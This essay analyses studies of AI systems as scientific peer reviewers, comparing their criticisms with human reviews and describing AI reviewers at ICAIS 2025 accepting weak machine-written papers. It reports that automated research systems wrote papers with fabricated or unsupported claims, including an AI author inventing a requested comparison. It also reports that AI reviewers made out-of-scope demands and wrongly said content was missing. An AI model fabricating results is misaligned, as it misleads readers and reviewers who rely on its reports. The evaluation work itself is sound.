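In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists rated each criticism separately, which measures accuracy more closely than a survey about whole reviews. The researchers chose 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, whose human reviews were public and whose manuscripts had been posted online before review. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed that early version as agents. They could open the supplementary files, read and run any submitted code, and search the web, but the publishers' sites were blocked so they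 could not find the published paper or its reviews. Each model could raise up to five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

The 45 scientists, who worked in the papers' subfields, spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct and clearly stated, rated 2 for significance, and supported by enough evidence. The researchers compared the AI reviewers with the human reviewers whom the scientists considered the best and the worst on each paper.

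| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead of about 12 points over the top-rated human is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from that reviewer. The comparison is demanding because the top-rated human was usually the best of about three reviewers.

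The AI reviewers were wrong more often, though. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was incorrect or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the top-rated human reviewer's. GPT-5.2 still ranked higher overall because a larger share of its correct criticisms addressed something important.

The 60.0% rate also doesn't measure how many useful criticisms an author receives. Human reviews contained about nine criticisms on average and AI reviews about four. Across all the ratings, the top-rated humans' criticisms passed all three tests 544 times and GPT-5.2's passed 259 times. The best human reviewer therefore gave authors roughly twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2, along with many more weak ones.

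The researchers describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them, because a reviewer allowed only five is unlikely to use one on a typo. The evidence on this is mixed. In a later benchmark, where an AI did the rating, GPT-5.4 did just as well with a limit of fifteen as with five. But Claude Opus 4.7 did better with a limit of five than inside OpenAIReview, which has no limit and made about 19 criticisms per paper.

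When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73.4%. Claude and Gemini each matched or beat the top-rated human on under a third of papers. The AI reviewers did worse here than when the scientists scored individual criticisms, possibly because the scientists gave human reviewers credit for broader coverage.

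### How far the experts agreed with each other

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Because they considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if they had assigned the same proportions of ratings at random. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer is much more common than the other. It was 0.82.

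On significance, the scientists gave the same rating 59.9% of the time, and both statistics were low (0.31 and 0.44). GPT-5.2's advantage came mostly from this category. Random disagreement among the scientists would make a difference between reviewers harder to see but wouldn't create one, though a shared preference could. The scientists could tell which reviews were the AI's, and each AI criticism came with a headline, quotations and a commentary, which might make an ordinary point seem more important.

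### Why three AI reviewers are worth fewer than three votes

The researchers also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, and GPT-5.4 judged which pairs matched. Between two AI reviewers, 21.0% of pairs matched, compared with 3.1% between two humans and 5.1% between a human and an AI. Another part of the study gives 20.9% for two AI reviewers and 3.4% for two humans.

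These percentages depend partly on how many criticisms each review makes. If two reviewers each make the same four criticisms, only four of the 16 possible pairs match, so complete agreement would score 25%. Two human reviewers who made the same nine criticisms would score only 11%. Part of the gap between AI and human reviewers therefore comes from the AI reviews being shorter. But the AI figure is close to its maximum, and the human figure is less than a third of its own. The AI reviewers repeated each other a little less than this suggests, because one broad criticism can match several narrower ones.

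Another set of results shows what the overlap costs. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and all three together raised 46.3%. If each AI reviewer had an independent 26.9% chance of raising any given criticism, three of them would raise

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 0.61

or 61%. Two would raise 47%. By this measure, three AI reviewers did the work of about two independent ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because some problems are more obvious than others and even independent reviewers would tend to find the same obvious ones.

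Shared blind spots matter more when AI reviewers vote on a paper. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, all three will miss it 30% of the time, and a unanimous vote to accept will be worth no more than a single vote. Real AI reviewers fall somewhere in between. Similarly, the same objection in three AI reviews is weaker confirmation than the same objection from three people, who rarely repeat each other.

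A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a given human's criticisms, and another human raised 25.8%, so replacing one human with one AI barely changed how much the reviews overlapped. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26.0% had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists considered 81.8% of these new criticisms correct, nearly the same share as for the rest, but less often gave them the top rating for significance.

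Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers did, but they made the same criticism only 46.3% of the time.

### What the experts complained about

The researchers sorted the scientists' 260 written comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The criticism was accurate, but the expert replied that the collaboration keeps this material internally at CERN and that nobody expects authors to release it with a paper.

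Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in seven lines with its own equation. The researchers attribute these errors to the length of the material, since an agent that has filled its working memory has to summarise what it has read and can lose details. The next most common problems were repetition among the three AI reviewers (28 comments) and vague or long-winded reviews (24).

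The 132 comments about strengths mostly praised the AI reviewers for doing tedious work that people skip. The AIs caught statistical mistakes, such as treating related measurements as independent. They also looked at the code, which impressed one expert who didn't have time to do so regularly. In that case, GPT-5.2 was the only reviewer to check whether the formula in a physics paper matched its algorithm. The two didn't match, so readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had run.

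Nature-family journals eventually published all 82 papers. The AI reviewers had to find ways to improve sound human work and were not asked whether to accept it.

### AI reviewers choose machine-written papers

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of AI reviewers judging AI-written papers. The team took eight papers that had won awards at ICML 2025, reduced each to a short specification, and had six automated research systems try to write a paper from it. The systems included the 2024 and 2025 versions of The AI Scientist, and most ran on models that were already old by 2026, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Of the 48 attempts, 3 produced nothing and 8 produced papers shorter than three pages. The team tidied the formatting and citations of the remaining 37 but did not change the science.

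They submitted these papers to the review platform of ICAIS 2025, the first International Conference on AI Scientists, held in Beijing in November 2025. According to UChicago CS's *UChicago Researchers Help Launch First International Conference on AI Scientists in Beijing* (2025), the conference invited papers that AI had written or helped to write, and used AI systems to evaluate them. James Evans, who had worried that language models are too agreeable for pathbreaking research, organised it with several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University. The platform's listing, AiraXiv's *ICAIS 2025*, covers topics from rainfall forecasting to quantum physics and includes two papers twice under different numbers.

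Three AI reviewers scored each of the 37 papers: DeepReviewer, SafeReviewer and a system from the Zhongguancun Academy, one of the organisers. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, DeepReviewer's scores matched human reviewers' scores better than earlier AI reviewers' did, though a retrained version did poorly on planted errors.

The platform accepted 10 of the 37 papers. Five came from a system called Agent Laboratory and none from the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. The AI reviewers' scores were not especially high. Agent Laboratory had the best, with a median of about 3.5 on what appears to be a scale of 1 to 6, and no system averaged more than 2 out of 4 for qualities such as soundness. The platform nevertheless accepted at least five of Agent Laboratory's eight possible papers, so its leniency probably came partly from a low threshold for acceptance. Gaddipati and colleagues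 don't say how the platform turned three reviews into a decision.

### What human experts made of the ten accepted papers

Three human reviewers then scored each accepted paper on a form modelled on the NeurIPS one. All the reviewers had at least graduate-level research experience in machine learning, and most had reviewed for leading conferences. Most systems' average scores were around reject or borderline reject. Agent Laboratory's papers averaged 3.2 out of 6, but their scores varied widely and included one strong accept. The only accepted paper from a system called AI Researcher received three strong rejects.

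The reviewers of that paper pointed out that its experimental section still contained placeholders, such as "[Dataset Name]" and "[Metric 1]". The AI reviewers passed the paper even though anyone who read that section would see the placeholders without checking the code.

Human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, according to the results section of *MLReplicate*. The abstract instead describes the 59% as a share of the accepted papers' automated reviews, which makes less sense.

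The overall scores of AI and human reviewers correlated at only 0.29 across the ten papers, and Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers don't reliably capture human judgement. With so few papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The test also left out papers that the AI reviewers had rejected, and removing the low end of a range usually lowers a correlation. The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and the importance of the contribution (0.84). If these figures hold up in a larger sample, the AI reviewers could partly tell sounder papers from weaker ones but didn't combine their judgements into an overall score as people would.

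Gaddipati and colleagues told the human reviewers that AI had written every paper, to stop them from reading the papers too charitably. This could easily have made the reviewers harsher, and there were no human-written papers to show by how much. Some of the gap between the AI and human verdicts is therefore likely due to human suspicion rather than AI leniency, though the placeholders would have counted against the paper whoever wrote it.

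No human reviewed the 27 papers that the AI reviewers rejected, so the false rejection rate is unknown, as it was at Agents4Science. If the experts would have rejected all ten accepted papers, which their average scores suggest but do not prove, the false acceptance rate was at least 27%. That minimum, 10 of 37, assumes they would also have rejected the other 27 papers, and the rate would be higher if they would have accepted any of those. The minimum is about half the rate at which the Automated Reviewer accepted human-written ICLR papers that humans had rejected, but the papers here were much worse than the ICLR papers.

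Human reviewers also had trouble with these manuscripts. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes papers without running any experiments. Yet human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system, and gave it slightly higher overall scores than the others. Gaddipati and colleagues cite its success as evidence that a system's design matters more than its computing budget. It could equally mean that human reviewers who see only the manuscript miss well-written fabrications.

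### Good criticisms and generous verdicts

GPT-5.2's criticisms were better than those of the best human reviewers, while the ICAIS reviewers accepted a paper with blanks where the dataset should have been. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies tested different reviewers. GPT-5.2 was a strong model with access to code, supplementary files and the web, while Gaddipati and colleagues used reviewers built for scoring manuscripts. Nobody has tried the GPT-5.2 agent on the same ten papers.

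Better models might not remove the conflict entirely, because judging criticisms and judging papers reward different things. A study that rates criticisms credits a reviewer for each good point and doesn't penalize it for what it missed. For example, a reviewer of a machine-written paper with an invented main result might criticize only the small dataset, a missing comparison, an unclear figure and an unexplained setting. All four criticisms could be correct, well supported and useful to the author, so the reviewer would get a very high score. If it then recommended acceptance because all four problems are fixable, its verdict would be badly wrong.

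A verdict also depends on how much each problem matters, and according to the experts, AI reviewers often overstated this. They treated a field's normal practice as a serious gap and exaggerated minor issues. A reviewer can be harsh in its comments and still lenient in its verdict. If it finds several faults in every paper, it has to discount them when it scores the paper, or it would reject everything. If it discounts a fatal fault as readily as a trivial one, a bad paper gets through. Neither the AAAI-26 system nor the agents in the Nature-family study had to do this, since they gave no scores or recommendations.

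What a reviewer needs to check also depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the paper. When a person reports an experiment in a paper good enough for *Nature Communications*, the experiment almost certainly took place, and the useful criticisms are about its design or interpretation. When an AI wrote the paper, the reviewer first has to ask whether the experiment happened. Requesting another comparison would improve the human's paper but can lead an AI author to invent one, as it did with Jr. AI Scientist.

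Not every AI reviewer is generous. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 was strict while Gemini gave high scores. If AI verdicts are the weak point, a conference can still make good use of AI criticisms and leave the scores to people, as AAAI-26 did. Its committee members could ignore an AI review they found trivial, and most said the AI review had not changed their minds.
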